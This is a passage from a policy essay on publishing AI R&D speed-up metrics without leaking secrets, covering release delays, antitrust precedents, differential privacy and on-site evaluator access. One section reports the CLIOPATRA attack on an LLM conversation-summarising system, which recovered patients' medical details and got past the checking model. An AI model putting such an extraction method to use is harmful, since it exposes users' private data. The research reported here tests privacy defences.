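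### What the totals leave out

The 46% average success rate that OpenAI reported for October on two-to-four-hour tasks covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen reported that agents mostly succeed at checking training runs and mostly fail at complex inference coding. The average also leaves out tasks that agents finished with help, and there can be many of these. According to OpenAI's September post, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months to July.

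Perhaps the most important difference that totals hide is between safety work and capability work. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on whether AI speeds up safety teams as much as other teams. They think safety research may be harder to accelerate, because improvements in safety are harder to measure than improvements in capability.

A company-wide speed-up figure would not show whether safety work is falling behind, because safety work is such a small part of the total. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing power in the week of July 13–20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Suppose a company measures the speed-up of safety and capability work separately, then averages the two weighted by computing power, with 6% for safety. If both have doubled in speed, the average is 2.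 If capability work has doubled in speed and safety work hasn't sped up at all, the average is 0.94 × 2 + 0.06 × 1 = 1.94. A report would probably round both to "about two".

The 6% figure seems worth publishing. It bears directly on a question governments care about, and rivals can do little with it because it doesn't identify any method. Anthropic also put the share of AI-driven research at about 12% for the same week. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But one week is a short window. A large training run that week would make safety's share look low even if the safety teams had all the chips they wanted. A quarterly average would be more informative and would probably leak less, because any single run would affect it less.

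Rounding can remove as much information as averaging. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version.

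The public wording, "less than two", was as consistent with 1.2 as with 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It's hard to see how that would have helped a competitor more, so the vaguer wording gave the public less information and protected almost nothing.

### How long a secret lasts

A developer can publish an exact figure instead of a blurred one if it waits until the secrets behind the figure have lost their value. The length of the wait depends on how fast methods spread between companies.

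The clearest past case is OpenAI's reasoning method. OpenAI had some version of it, under the name Q*, by November 2023 and released o1 in September 2024, which Buck's *How useful is the information you get* counts as ten months of secrecy. On January 20, 2025, a little over four months after o1's release, DeepSeek released R1, along with its weights and a paper describing how it was trained. R1 scored about as well as o1 on several mathematics and coding tests.

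Buck, an AI safety researcher outside the companies, adds that OpenAI had reportedly assumed, wrongly, that its competitors already knew about the method. A developer can also wrongly assume that its competitors don't know something. OpenAI and Anthropic both knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which give the best balance between model size and training data, before Google DeepMind published them. Each company may have thought it had a lead.

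Buck guesses that working inside one frontier developer is currently worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future of public and semi-public information, including rumours. The median employee Buck asked had a similar view. This estimate is of how much the information helps someone working on AI safety. A competitor would most want algorithms and architecture, which Buck regards as historically the least important kind of inside knowledge for safety.

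Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer a rougher measure. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. Buck takes the small gap as a sign that the leading companies don't have many important secrets. But open-weight developers probably rely a lot on distillation, training a model on a stronger one's answers. Distillation copies abilities without the methods that produced them, so their methods may be further behind than their scores. They also tend to have fewer chips, which would widen the gap in scores even if they knew every method. A commenter on Buck's post had the impression that secrets flow much more readily between the leading companies than from them to open-weight developers. If so, the developers who take longest to learn the secrets also tend to have less computing power to use them.

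A fixed delay of six months would have been too short to protect the research behind o1, but a year would have been about right. If OpenAI had published a quarterly table of computing power by research direction six months after each quarter ended, the table for the last quarter of 2023 would have come out at the end of June 2024, more than ten weeks before o1. If it showed RL for reasoning taking a growing share, rivals could have started work on reasoning models early. With a twelve-month delay, the same table would have appeared at the end of December 2024, when o1 was on sale and rivals were already building their own reasoning models.

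A developer could instead tie publication to an event, releasing the records for a method once a model built with it is on sale. That fits the o1 case better than any fixed delay, since launching the product reveals that the method works. But it gives the developer control of the date. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz, discusses a model that Anthropic intends to use only internally. Records tied to that model's release would never come out. Buck expects the gap between internal and public models to grow if one company pulls far ahead, because it would feel less pressure to sell its best model. In that case, an event rule would delay the records longest when outsiders most needed them.

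### What a delay hides

Research continues during a release delay, so the progress hidden, measured in time at the old pace, equals the length of the delay multiplied by the acceleration factor. If research moves twice as fast as before, a six-month delay hides what would previously have been a year of progress.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate of the factor for Anthropic as 1.9, based on the benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

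| Delay | Hidden at 1.3 times the old pace | Hidden at twice the old pace | Hidden at 3 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 3.9 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 7.8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 15.6 months | 24 months | 36 months |

The "old pace" is Anthropic's average from March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), described the company as moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a slightly different comparison, because the reference period had ended by November 2025.

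The table assumes a constant pace. If the factor rose steadily from 2 to 4 during a six-month delay, it would average 3, and the delay would hide 18 months of progress at the former pace instead of 12. Overseers watching for runaway progress worry about this kind of rise, so a delay hides the most progress in the case that matters most to them.

Anthropic's policy threshold is two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate within a single year. If a company crossed this threshold and published its figures twelve months late, the public would learn about the first month of such progress after another two years' worth had already happened.

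A faster pace of research makes secrets expire sooner, and so allows shorter delays, only if rivals speed up too. If every frontier developer is moving twice as fast, each will probably rediscover its rivals' methods in about half the time, and a six-month delay could protect secrets as well as a one-year delay did before. If only one company has accelerated, its secrets last as long as before because its rivals still make discoveries at the old speed, but any given delay hides twice as much progress. METR found a factor of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, which may mean that Anthropic has accelerated while its rivals have not, though METR also suggested explanations related to how well Anthropic's models are tuned to benchmarks.

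### How late the 2026 figures were

Developers published their own figures fairly quickly in 2026. OpenAI's September post included data from mid-August, about three weeks old, and on November 18 OpenAI published figures for October. Anthropic took longer to publish its computing-power snapshot, which covered the week to July 20 and came out on September 17. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that everyone should try to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows".

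Anthropic's August risk report covered events up to July 15, a lag of about a month. Mowshowitz thought that lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "quite a while". Outside review took longer. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5, 113 days after July 15. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If AI progress was running at twice its earlier pace, those 113 days were equivalent to more than seven months at the earlier pace.

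An earlier review had a similar lag. METR (2026), published on May 8, assessed the same section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a staff survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

| Publication | Data or events up to | Published | Lag |
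|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration | October 29 (end of METR's work) | November 5 | 7 days |
| OpenAI's November report | October | November 18 | about 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's September report | mid-August | September 6 | about 3 weeks |
| Anthropic's risk report | July 15 | August | about 1 month |
| Anthropic's compute snapshot | July 20 | September 17 | 59 days |
| METR's review of the August risk report | July 15 | November 5 | 113 days |

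These lags look like the time it takes to compile, check and clear a document. If they also protected secrets, they did so only slightly, since even the longest was shorter than the gap between o1 and R1. METR's assessment shows that a check need not be slow when the evaluator is already inside the company. METR started work on August 12, months before it published, so it could include findings that were almost up to date.

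Public benchmarks lag because outsiders can test a model only after its release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when it includes the company's recent internal models as well as its released ones. From released models alone, a sceptic could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed apart from one jump. The missing data points were the newest, which heavily affect whether a change in the trend is visible.

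Infrequent reporting also adds delay. Buck mentions that a California law, SB 53, already requires companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on risks from models they use internally. Even if a company files on time, the state might not learn about something that happens the day after a report until three months later. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, those three months could contain up to half a year of progress at the old pace.

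### Precedents in competition law

Competition authorities have applied rules of this kind to real industries. They worry that firms which see each other's prices and output can keep prices high without making an agreement. That harm is different from a leaked method, but the authorities also have to judge whether a competitor can work out from shared figures what another firm is doing now.

In 1996 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission set out a "safety zone" for hospitals and other health care providers that wanted to compare prices and wages. The agencies would normally leave such an exchange alone if:

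- a third party, such as a consultant or trade association, ran the survey;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five providers contributed to each statistic;
- no provider accounted for more than 25% of any statistic;
- nobody could identify a particular provider's figures from the results.

Lawyers in other industries came to treat these conditions as general guidance. The four-company total from earlier in this section would have failed them because it has too few contributors and two of the four exceed the 25% limit. A total for the five leading AI developers would have enough contributors, but OpenAI would probably exceed the limit, given Epoch AI's estimate of its share.

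The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, calling it too permissive on information sharing, and the Federal Trade Commission did the same in July. In a speech the day before the department acted, Doha Mekki, then a senior official in its antitrust division, gave part of the reasoning. She said algorithms can now take in large amounts of old and pooled data and still infer a competitor's strategy, so data that were harmless in 1996 might not be today. In September 2023, the department sued Agri Stats, which collects detailed figures from meat processors and sells them reports. In earlier private lawsuits over chicken prices, buyers had alleged that processors could identify the competitor behind a supposedly anonymous row in those reports.

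Disclosure rules that assume a reader with ordinary means are poorly suited to AI developers. The developers' models are, in effect, the best software available for inferring hidden figures, and each developer can combine a published total with its own records, job listings and estimates of its rivals' chips. A fixed threshold that worked for hospitals in the 1990s would probably be too weak against them.

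Competition law could also apply to the developers themselves. Anthropic proposed its metrics days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Rivals that exchange figures on their capacity while discussing how to limit it are likely to draw antitrust scrutiny, whatever their motives. If a government collects the figures, the companies avoid exchanging them directly, but if it then publishes totals from which they can work out each other's figures, they end up with much the same information.

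The European Commission took a more flexible line in its June 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. It treats properly aggregated data as much less risky than figures for individual firms, but warns that even aggregated data can help firms coordinate in a very tight oligopoly. It also sets no fixed age at which data become harmless, because that depends on the market. As an example, it suggests that data may count as historic when they are several times older than the industry's usual pricing cycle or contract length. In a 1992 decision on an exchange of data among tractor makers in the United Kingdom, it had treated figures for individual companies as historic after a year.

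Research has no pricing cycle, but the nearest equivalent is perhaps the time a competitor needs to turn a hint into a working method, which was about four months in the case of o1 and R1. If "several times" means three, research data would become historic after a year, as in the tractor decision. If research were moving at twice its former pace, overseers who had only year-old data would be behind by what used to be two years of progress.

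## Differential privacy for research records

Cell-size and dominance rules depend on a guess about what competitors already know, and a competitor with good outside estimates can defeat them. Differential privacy avoids this guess by setting a mathematical limit on how much any one unit in the data, such as a person or an experiment, can change what a company publishes. The company meets the limit by adding random noise, and the limit holds regardless of a reader's computing power or other sources. Computer scientists introduced differential privacy in 2006, after earlier attempts at protecting data had failed; *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes those failures. Most users have wanted to protect people, but a frontier developer would usually need to hide a whole line of work, which is much harder.

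### The definition

Take two versions of a company's records that are identical except that one unit is missing from one of them. Statisticians call these neighbouring datasets. Let *M* be the procedure that turns records into a published result, with some randomness in it. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours *D* and *D*′ and every set *E* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

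In words, anything the company might publish is almost as likely without the unit as with it. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0.1, including the unit can raise the probability of any result by at most 11%. At ε = 1 it can multiply the probability by up to 2.7, and at ε = 10 by up to 22,000, which is hardly a limit. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, often one in a thousand or much less. Many methods don't need it and have δ = 0.

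When δ is zero, e^ε caps the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. In the earlier compute-table example, a ratio of 12 raised a rival's belief from 10% to 57%. A figure published with ε = 1 could multiply the odds by at most 2.7, so the rival's belief would end at 23% or below. Allowing a ratio of 12 would require an ε of about 2.5. The cap applies only if the method's success affects only the records of its own research direction.

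The usual way to meet the limit for a count is Laplace noise. The company first works out the sensitivity, which is the most that one unit can change the figure. If the unit is one experiment, a count of experiments has a sensitivity of 1. The company then draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, and adds it to the true count. The spread of the distribution depends on its scale *b*:

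*b* = sensitivity / ε

Removing a unit moves the centre of the distribution by at most the sensitivity. With Laplace noise of scale *b*, this changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity/*b*), which is e^ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × *b*, or about 1.4*b*.

The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the total. Noise that hides one person in a survey of a million is tiny next to the survey's totals, so differential privacy suits large populations in which each member contributes little.

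### Budgets and groups

Each release uses up some protection. If a company publishes two figures about the same records, each with ε = 0.5, together they have ε = 1. This rule is called composition, and it is why people call ε a privacy budget. Without a limit on the total, a company could publish the same count 100 times with fresh noise each time, and a reader could average the results to remove nine-tenths of the noise. Calculations on a published figure use none of the budget, so a rival gains no extra information about the protected unit by putting the figure through a better model.

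The privacy budget has to cover everyone who publishes from the same records. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, describe this problem in US employment statistics, where 54 bodies (the states, some territories and the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics) each own part of the data and can publish separately. The bureau currently protects its tables by leaving figures out, but a reader could combine its release with one body's to undo the protection of another body's data. A developer's blog posts, its filings with a state and an outside evaluator's report would likewise draw on one budget, and somebody would have to track how much of it each release uses.

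The guarantee weakens in a similar way for groups. A method that protects one unit with ε protects a group of *k* units with *k* × ε, because each removal contributes another factor of e^ε. A research direction with 400 experiments, each protected with ε = 1, has a joint ε of 400. The resulting limit of e^400 is too loose to constrain any evidence a rival could see.

### One experiment or one direction

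The US standards agency, NIST, defines the *unit of privacy* in its glossary as the choice of which datasets count as neighbours. For research productivity data, this choice matters more than the value of ε. Suppose a developer ran 10,000 experiments in a quarter, with at most 50 by any one researcher and at most 400 in any one research direction. It wants to publish the total and counts for a few categories with ε = 1.

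| Unit hidden | Noise scale | Standard deviation | Share of the 10,000 total | Share of a category of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment | 1 | 1.4 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| One researcher (up to 50 experiments) | 50 | 71 | 0.7% | 7% |
| One direction (up to 400 experiments) | 400 | 566 | 6% | 57% |

Noise calibrated to hide one experiment does not hide a research direction that spans hundreds. If a category held 600 experiments last quarter and a new direction has added 400, the published figure will be within three or four of 1,000, and a rival will see the jump as clearly as if there were no noise. The company could still truthfully advertise differential privacy with ε = 1, a strict value compared with most published systems.

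Noise that hides the research direction leaves the company's total readable but makes the category count too inaccurate to be useful. If the true count were 1,000, the published count would be off by more than 1,200 about one time in 20, and negative about one time in 25.

Adding more categories does not require more noise in each count. A research direction with 400 experiments can change the counts in a table by at most 400 combined, so a privacy budget of 1 covers ten categories with noise of scale 400 in each. Adding up the ten noisy counts gives a total whose noise has a standard deviation of about 1,790, or 18% of the total. If the company wants a more accurate total, it has to use part of the budget to publish it separately.

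The error on the total depends on how much of the work one direction can account for. Here the largest direction could have 4% of the experiments, so the error is √2 × 4%, or just under 6%. Reducing it to 1% with the same ε would require that no direction have more than about 0.7% of the experiments, so the company would need more than 140 directions. Differential privacy therefore faces the same obstacle as a dominance rule, because frontier research includes a few very large directions.

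The company also has to enforce the limit of 400, and it can't base that limit on the quarter's largest direction, because the limit would then reveal the direction's size. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a system that handles the equivalent problem for people who write many reviews. The system adds up each person's contributions and shrinks any sum above a public limit down to that limit before it adds noise. In research records, a direction with 1,500 experiments would count as 400, so the total would be 1,100 too low. Overseers would lose some of the surge in activity that they most wanted to see.

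An error of 6% is probably tolerable for measuring a company's overall speed. Suppose quarterly experiments double from 10,000 to 20,000 while the limit per direction stays at 400, and the two figures share a privacy budget of 1. The noise in each figure then has a standard deviation of 1,131, and the ratio between them is about 2, give or take 0.25. That is less uncertainty than METR reported for Anthropic's acceleration. An error of 57%, however, is too large for measuring anything about a particular kind of research.

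### Twelve quarters on one budget

The error grows much larger if the company reports every quarter. Suppose it publishes its total for twelve quarters and wants to hide a direction that may be active throughout, with a total ε of 1. Each release gets one-twelfth of the privacy budget, so the noise scale is 4,800 and the standard deviation is 6,788, or 68% of a quarterly total of 10,000.

The company could renew the budget every quarter instead and keep the error at 6%. But its guarantee for a three-year direction would then be ε = 12, which allows a likelihood ratio of about 160,000. Several other arrangements fall in between:

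| Arrangement | Standard deviation of the noise | Share of the published total |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve quarterly totals, Laplace noise | 6,788 | 68% |
| Twelve quarterly totals, Gaussian noise, δ = 0.001 | about 3,570 | 36% |
| Quarterly totals, budget of 1 for any four quarters in a row | 2,263 | 23% |
| Three annual totals | 6,788 | 17% |
| One three-year total | 6,788 | 6% |

Gaussian noise follows a bell curve. It needs a δ above zero, but privacy loss adds up more slowly over repeated releases. As Webb and colleagues explain, the privacy losses of successive releases combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total for twelve equal releases is about 3.5 times the loss from one, not twelve times. For a single release with these values, Laplace noise gives a smaller error, 6% against about 10%.

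The four-quarter arrangement relies on algorithmic secrets expiring. If rivals will know a method within a year anyway, the company has little reason to keep protecting that year's records after that. The total ε reaches 3 over three years, but by then two-thirds of it concerns research that is no longer secret. An error of 23% would still hide most ordinary quarterly changes, but not a doubling.

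Releasing totals less often also improves relative accuracy, because a longer period covers more experiments while the noise stays the same. A three-year total is accurate to 6%, but it arrives far too late to warn anybody.

The company can publish more accurate running totals if it only needs to protect a smaller unit, such as a direction's experiments in any one quarter. It can add noise once to each quarter's new experiments, with ε = 1, and let readers add up the quarters. The noise partly cancels, so the three-year total of 120,000 has a standard deviation of about 1,960, under 2%. If the company instead added fresh noise to the running total every quarter, the first quarter's experiments would count in all twelve figures and use up twelve shares of the budget, and the standard deviation would be 6,788 for the same overall ε.

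On a live dashboard that updates every hour, even this noise builds up, and after three years (26,280 hours) it would reach 162 times the noise on a single figure. The company can instead add noise to the totals for blocks of one hour, two hours, four, eight and so on. The total for the first seven hours is then the sum of the noisy totals for hours 1–4, hours 5–6 and hour 7. Every experiment falls into 15 blocks, and no running total needs more than 14, so the noise is at most 56 times that on a single figure. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, the standard monograph, covers such streams of data. The protection again applies to one short period, and a research direction that runs for months gets far less.

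### Secrets about the whole company

Differential privacy is designed to reveal facts about a population. A medical study should be able to show that smoking causes cancer, even though readers then learn something about every smoker, including those who refused to take part. In research records, a fact about the records as a whole may be the secret that needs protecting.

Suppose a developer decides that RL works better than it had thought, and all its research directions start using more of it. RL experiments rise from 2,000 a quarter to 6,000. If the developer adds enough noise to hide any one direction, each published figure has a standard deviation of 566, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 800. The rise of 4,000 is five times that, so a rival would easily detect the change of strategy, even though the noise protects each direction.

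Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised a more general objection in 2011 with their "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method can be both useful and private without assumptions about how the data were generated. *Verifying Pufferfish Privacy in Hidden Markov Models* (2020) concludes from this that what a reader already knows about the data is crucial, and adds that differential privacy keeps its full strength only when the entries are unrelated to each other.

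Hiding one person's record does little for that person when other records reveal the same information. If one member of a family of ten has a contagious disease, probably all ten do, and the other nine records will show it. Research ideas spread in a similar way. Suppose researchers working on one direction discover a useful trick in January, and nine other directions have adopted it by March, with 400 experiments in each of the ten. The count of experiments that use the trick is then 4,000, but it would have been zero if the trick had failed. Noise of scale 400 is designed to hide a difference of 400, which is one direction's contribution. For a difference of 4,000, it allows a likelihood ratio of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

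In 2014 Kifer and Machanavajjhala published a framework called Pufferfish that lets the data holder state what it wants to hide. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) sets out its three ingredients:

- a set of secrets, meaning facts about the data that the holder might want to hide;
- a set of pairs of secrets that a reader should be unable to tell apart;
- a set of probability distributions, each a belief that a reader might hold about how the data arose.

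A method satisfies Pufferfish with parameter ε if, for every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂, every distribution θ in the set and every possible result *w*,

Pr[*M*(*X*) = *w* | *s*₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*X*) = *w* | *s*₂, θ]

The developer in the RL example could choose the pair "most of our directions have moved to RL" and "few of them have". If rivals would expect 6,000 RL experiments in one case and 2,000 in the other, the noise on the RL count has to cover a gap of 4,000. With ε = 1, its standard deviation is about 5,660, which makes the published count useless. But if the company would have run 10,000 experiments in total in either case, it can publish that total exactly, because the total doesn't depend on the secret. Under ordinary differential privacy, it would have to add noise to both numbers.

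To release a figure that precise, the developer has to guess what its rivals believe, which differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary. If a rival knows that RL experiments are small and numerous, for instance, then the total does depend on the secret, and the exact figure reveals it. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) notes that the general framework is hard to turn into working methods. The framework's guarantees also don't always combine in a simple way over repeated releases. Researchers have since built more specialised versions, including attribute privacy, in which the secret is a property of the whole dataset. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) uses Pufferfish to explain what a differential privacy guarantee still means when the records in the data influence each other.

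None of these frameworks lets a developer hide a strategic shift and also publish an accurate measure of it. A developer can still use them to find out which other figures are safe to publish.

### Tests on business statistics

Statistics on firms are probably the closest large-scale precedent, because a few firms often account for much of a total, as a few directions do in research. Webb and colleagues worked with the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which covers more than ten million US workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics protects the data by leaving out cells, which removes about 60% of roughly 3.6 million figures.

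Ordinary differential privacy that protects each workplace as a unit does no better. Disneyland employs about 36,000 people in one California county, and noise large enough to hide its presence in the data would make the county's employment figures meaningless. When Webb and colleagues tried this approach on artificial data for New Jersey and Rhode Island, they found the results "fairly useless".

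An alternative is to give large firms weaker guarantees than small ones, as in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023). Webb and colleagues think that policymakers would struggle to defend this. They propose using noise to hide only a workplace's exact numbers, since the existence of a workplace like Disneyland is already public. Each workplace gets a band around its true value, and a reader can't easily tell apart two values within the band.

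The band around a value contains every number whose square root is within a chosen distance of that value's square root. For employment, the distance was 0.5. For a shop with nine workers, the square root is 3, so the band runs from 2.5² to 3.5², or about 6 to 12 workers. Disneyland's band is about 35,800 to 36,200. Larger employers get a wider band in absolute terms but a narrower one as a percentage of their employment.

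Webb and colleagues tested the method on real, confidential employment records for one state. With the better of their two ways of adding noise, the state total was off by 118 jobs. In their comparisons by industry, all but the smallest groups were within 3% of the true figures. The typical county total was off by 11 jobs, but the average error across counties was more than 4,000, so at least one county's total must have been very far off.

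The same band around a direction with 400 experiments would run from 380 to 420. A rival would learn that the direction exists and roughly how big it is, which is the information the developer most wants to hide. A band wide enough to cover a rise from 200 experiments to 1,500 would need a distance of nearly 25 instead of 0.5. So the method suits cases where rivals already know about a line of work and only the amount is sensitive, such as the split of computing power between research and serving customers.

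### Tests on AI usage logs

Productivity reports also contain words, including the names of the categories they sort research agents' work into. A category's name can leak more than its size. Developers have already faced a similar problem with their users' conversations.

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, summarises conversations with language models, groups similar ones, drops the small groups, describes the rest and has another model check the descriptions for private details. It has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system and recovered medical details from up to 65% of the artificial patient chats they targeted, with almost no false answers. Guessing from the patients' known symptoms alone succeeded 22% of the time. The checking model approved all 163 descriptions that leaked a patient's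 disease.

In August 2026 Anthropic opened Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers in a pilot programme. It reported that its hired testers had been unable to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers did not consider an outsider who adds their own conversations to the data. This attack may be impractical at full scale, since it worked on about 2% of targets with Claude models when the system analysed 100,000 chats, but it was right about every target it reached.

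Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, rebuilt Clio's approach at Google with differential privacy at each stage. Urania adds noise when it groups the conversations, when it counts the size of each group and when it picks the keywords that describe the group. The language model that writes the descriptions sees only the keywords. The unit of privacy is one conversation. Liu and colleagues compared the topics that Urania found with those from a simplified Clio that had no such protection:

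| Total ε | Topic overlap with the unprotected system |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.91 |
| 17 | 0.72 |
| 14 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.08 |

The totals add up the separate budgets for grouping, group sizes, keywords and the list of allowed keywords. Even the strictest setting is much looser than the ε of 1 in the 10,000-experiment example, and it lost almost all the topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. A language model acting as judge preferred the private descriptions 62–70% of the time, but it scored both the private and non-private descriptions below 1.4 out of 5, so the preference means little.

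Even a loose privacy budget gave some protection against the attack on Clio. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attack's confident answers were correct, depending on the language model, compared with 100% against Clio itself. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%.

Later work from Google shows that a large dataset allows strong privacy with little loss of accuracy. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini. All their statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04. At that ε, the noise needed to hide one conversation in a count has a standard deviation of about 35, which is tiny compared with 2.1 million. But the guarantee is still for a single conversation, so someone with 100 conversations in the data would have a joint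 ε of up to 4.

Another successor, *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), dropped Urania's grouping step, which produces nearly random groups when the privacy budget is tight. It counts keywords, adds noise to the counts, keeps the common keywords and has a language model build topics from them. On a tighter budget, it keeps fewer keywords and the topics become broader. If no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. This does not harm privacy, but it could mislead an overseer, who would see a plausible list of research topics that contained no information about the company.

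*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real one, so that readers can run their own queries on it. On a public set of chatbot conversations, its tables gave correct answers to factual questions 12.7 percentage points more often than the best earlier method. For research logs, such a table could show which kinds of task agents do at each stage of a project. The method still struggles with long conversations that change subject many times, and an agent's working session may be similar.

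The keyword rule would hide new techniques well. Suppose the unit is a research direction, each direction names one technique, and the company publishes a technique only if its noisy count passes a threshold. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, the threshold is 1 + ln(1/0.002), or about 7.2. A technique that only one direction uses would be published one time in a thousand, and one that eight directions use would usually be published. But if each direction names five techniques, the noise increases and the threshold rises to about 40. A company with 25 directions would then almost never publish anything, because the rule, which works on millions of conversations, would have too few units.

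Razeghi's system avoids this by fixing the list of labels in advance, from public or separate data, so that the private records affect only the numbers. A developer could do the same with a public list of research stages or well-known methods. This would hide any technique that is not on the list, as the developer wants. But it would also hide any new kind of work that agents had begun to do, which overseers might care about more than anything on the list.

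Urania and its successors process conversations, complaints and reviews. They do not show whether any developer has used differential privacy on research productivity data. OpenAI's cut-off for its agents' success rates is a cell-size rule, which does not guarantee differential privacy.

### Who draws the noise

Differential privacy assumes that whoever adds the noise does so honestly. A developer has a stake in the reported figure, which may determine whether the developer has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy or whether a government steps in. *Trust but Verify* (2021) examines this problem for transport companies that report data to a public authority. A company might choose noise that suits it instead of drawing the noise at random.

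A company that wanted to look slower could easily cheat by drawing 20 random numbers and using the lowest. With noise of scale 400, it would typically understate its 10,000 experiments by nearly 1,100, or 11%. Readers couldn't prove the cheating from the published figure, because a single random draw comes out that low about 3% of the time. The company couldn't clear itself by publishing the random number afterwards, since anyone could then subtract it and get the exact count.

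*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) describes how a data holder can use cryptography to prove to a verifier that it calculated a published figure correctly. The holder first commits to the true count and the noise, so that it can't change them later and the verifier can't read them. The noise can be the number of heads in a long series of coin flips to which both sides contribute, so that neither can steer the outcome. The holder then proves that the published figure equals the committed count plus this noise, without revealing the count or the noise.

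The proof does not show that the sealed count was accurate. A developer could leave out the experiments that its agents ran overnight, or count a sweep of 48 runs as one experiment, and the proof would still verify. Bucknall and colleagues list assurance that the information is accurate and reliable among the things an evaluator may need from a developer. Someone independent has to inspect the logs to provide that assurance. An evaluator that has inspected them can also draw the noise itself, which makes the cryptography unnecessary.

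## On-site-only analysis

On-site-only analysis lets outside evaluators study a developer's logs on its premises or within its systems without receiving a copy. The developer doesn't need to blur or delay anything they read, so they see far better evidence than a published table could offer. They can take out only results approved in a final review, and the public sees just those results.

### How the arrangement works

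The company and the evaluator first agree on which people will do the analysis. The company usually asks them about conflicts of interest, and each of them signs a confidentiality agreement. They work on computers that the company owns and manages, so the records never reach a machine outside its control. Their accounts give them access to certain systems, such as the experiment tracker, the scheduler that assigns chips to jobs, the code or the staff chat. This access can be as wide as an employee's or as narrow as one folder.

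The evaluator's notes, including figures and remarks from interviews, also stay on the company's computers. Anything the evaluator wants to publish goes to a reviewer, who checks each number, chart and sentence for secrets. A good reviewer also checks whether someone could uncover a secret by comparing the material with the company's earlier releases (differencing).

When a statistical agency lets academics analyse census records, its reviewers have no stake in the results. A frontier developer's reviewer, however, works for the company the results are about, and could remove an embarrassing finding on the pretext of protecting a secret. Much of what evaluators negotiate is meant to prevent this.

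### Other ways of letting outsiders in

| Arrangement | Where the records are | What the analyst sees | Likeliest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement with data sent out | The analyst's own machines | Everything sent | Theft or careless copying |
| Secure room | A locked room that the data holder runs | Raw records from a fixed extract | Memory |
| On-site-only analysis | The company's working systems | Raw records, live tools and staff | Memory |
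| Remote queries | The company's machines | Only the answers | Combinations of answers |
| Secure enclave | A sealed part of a processor | The output of an agreed program | Combinations of outputs |

A confidentiality agreement lets a company sue after a leak, but the rival will still know the method. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR non-public information about how they used AI internally and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company approved what METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

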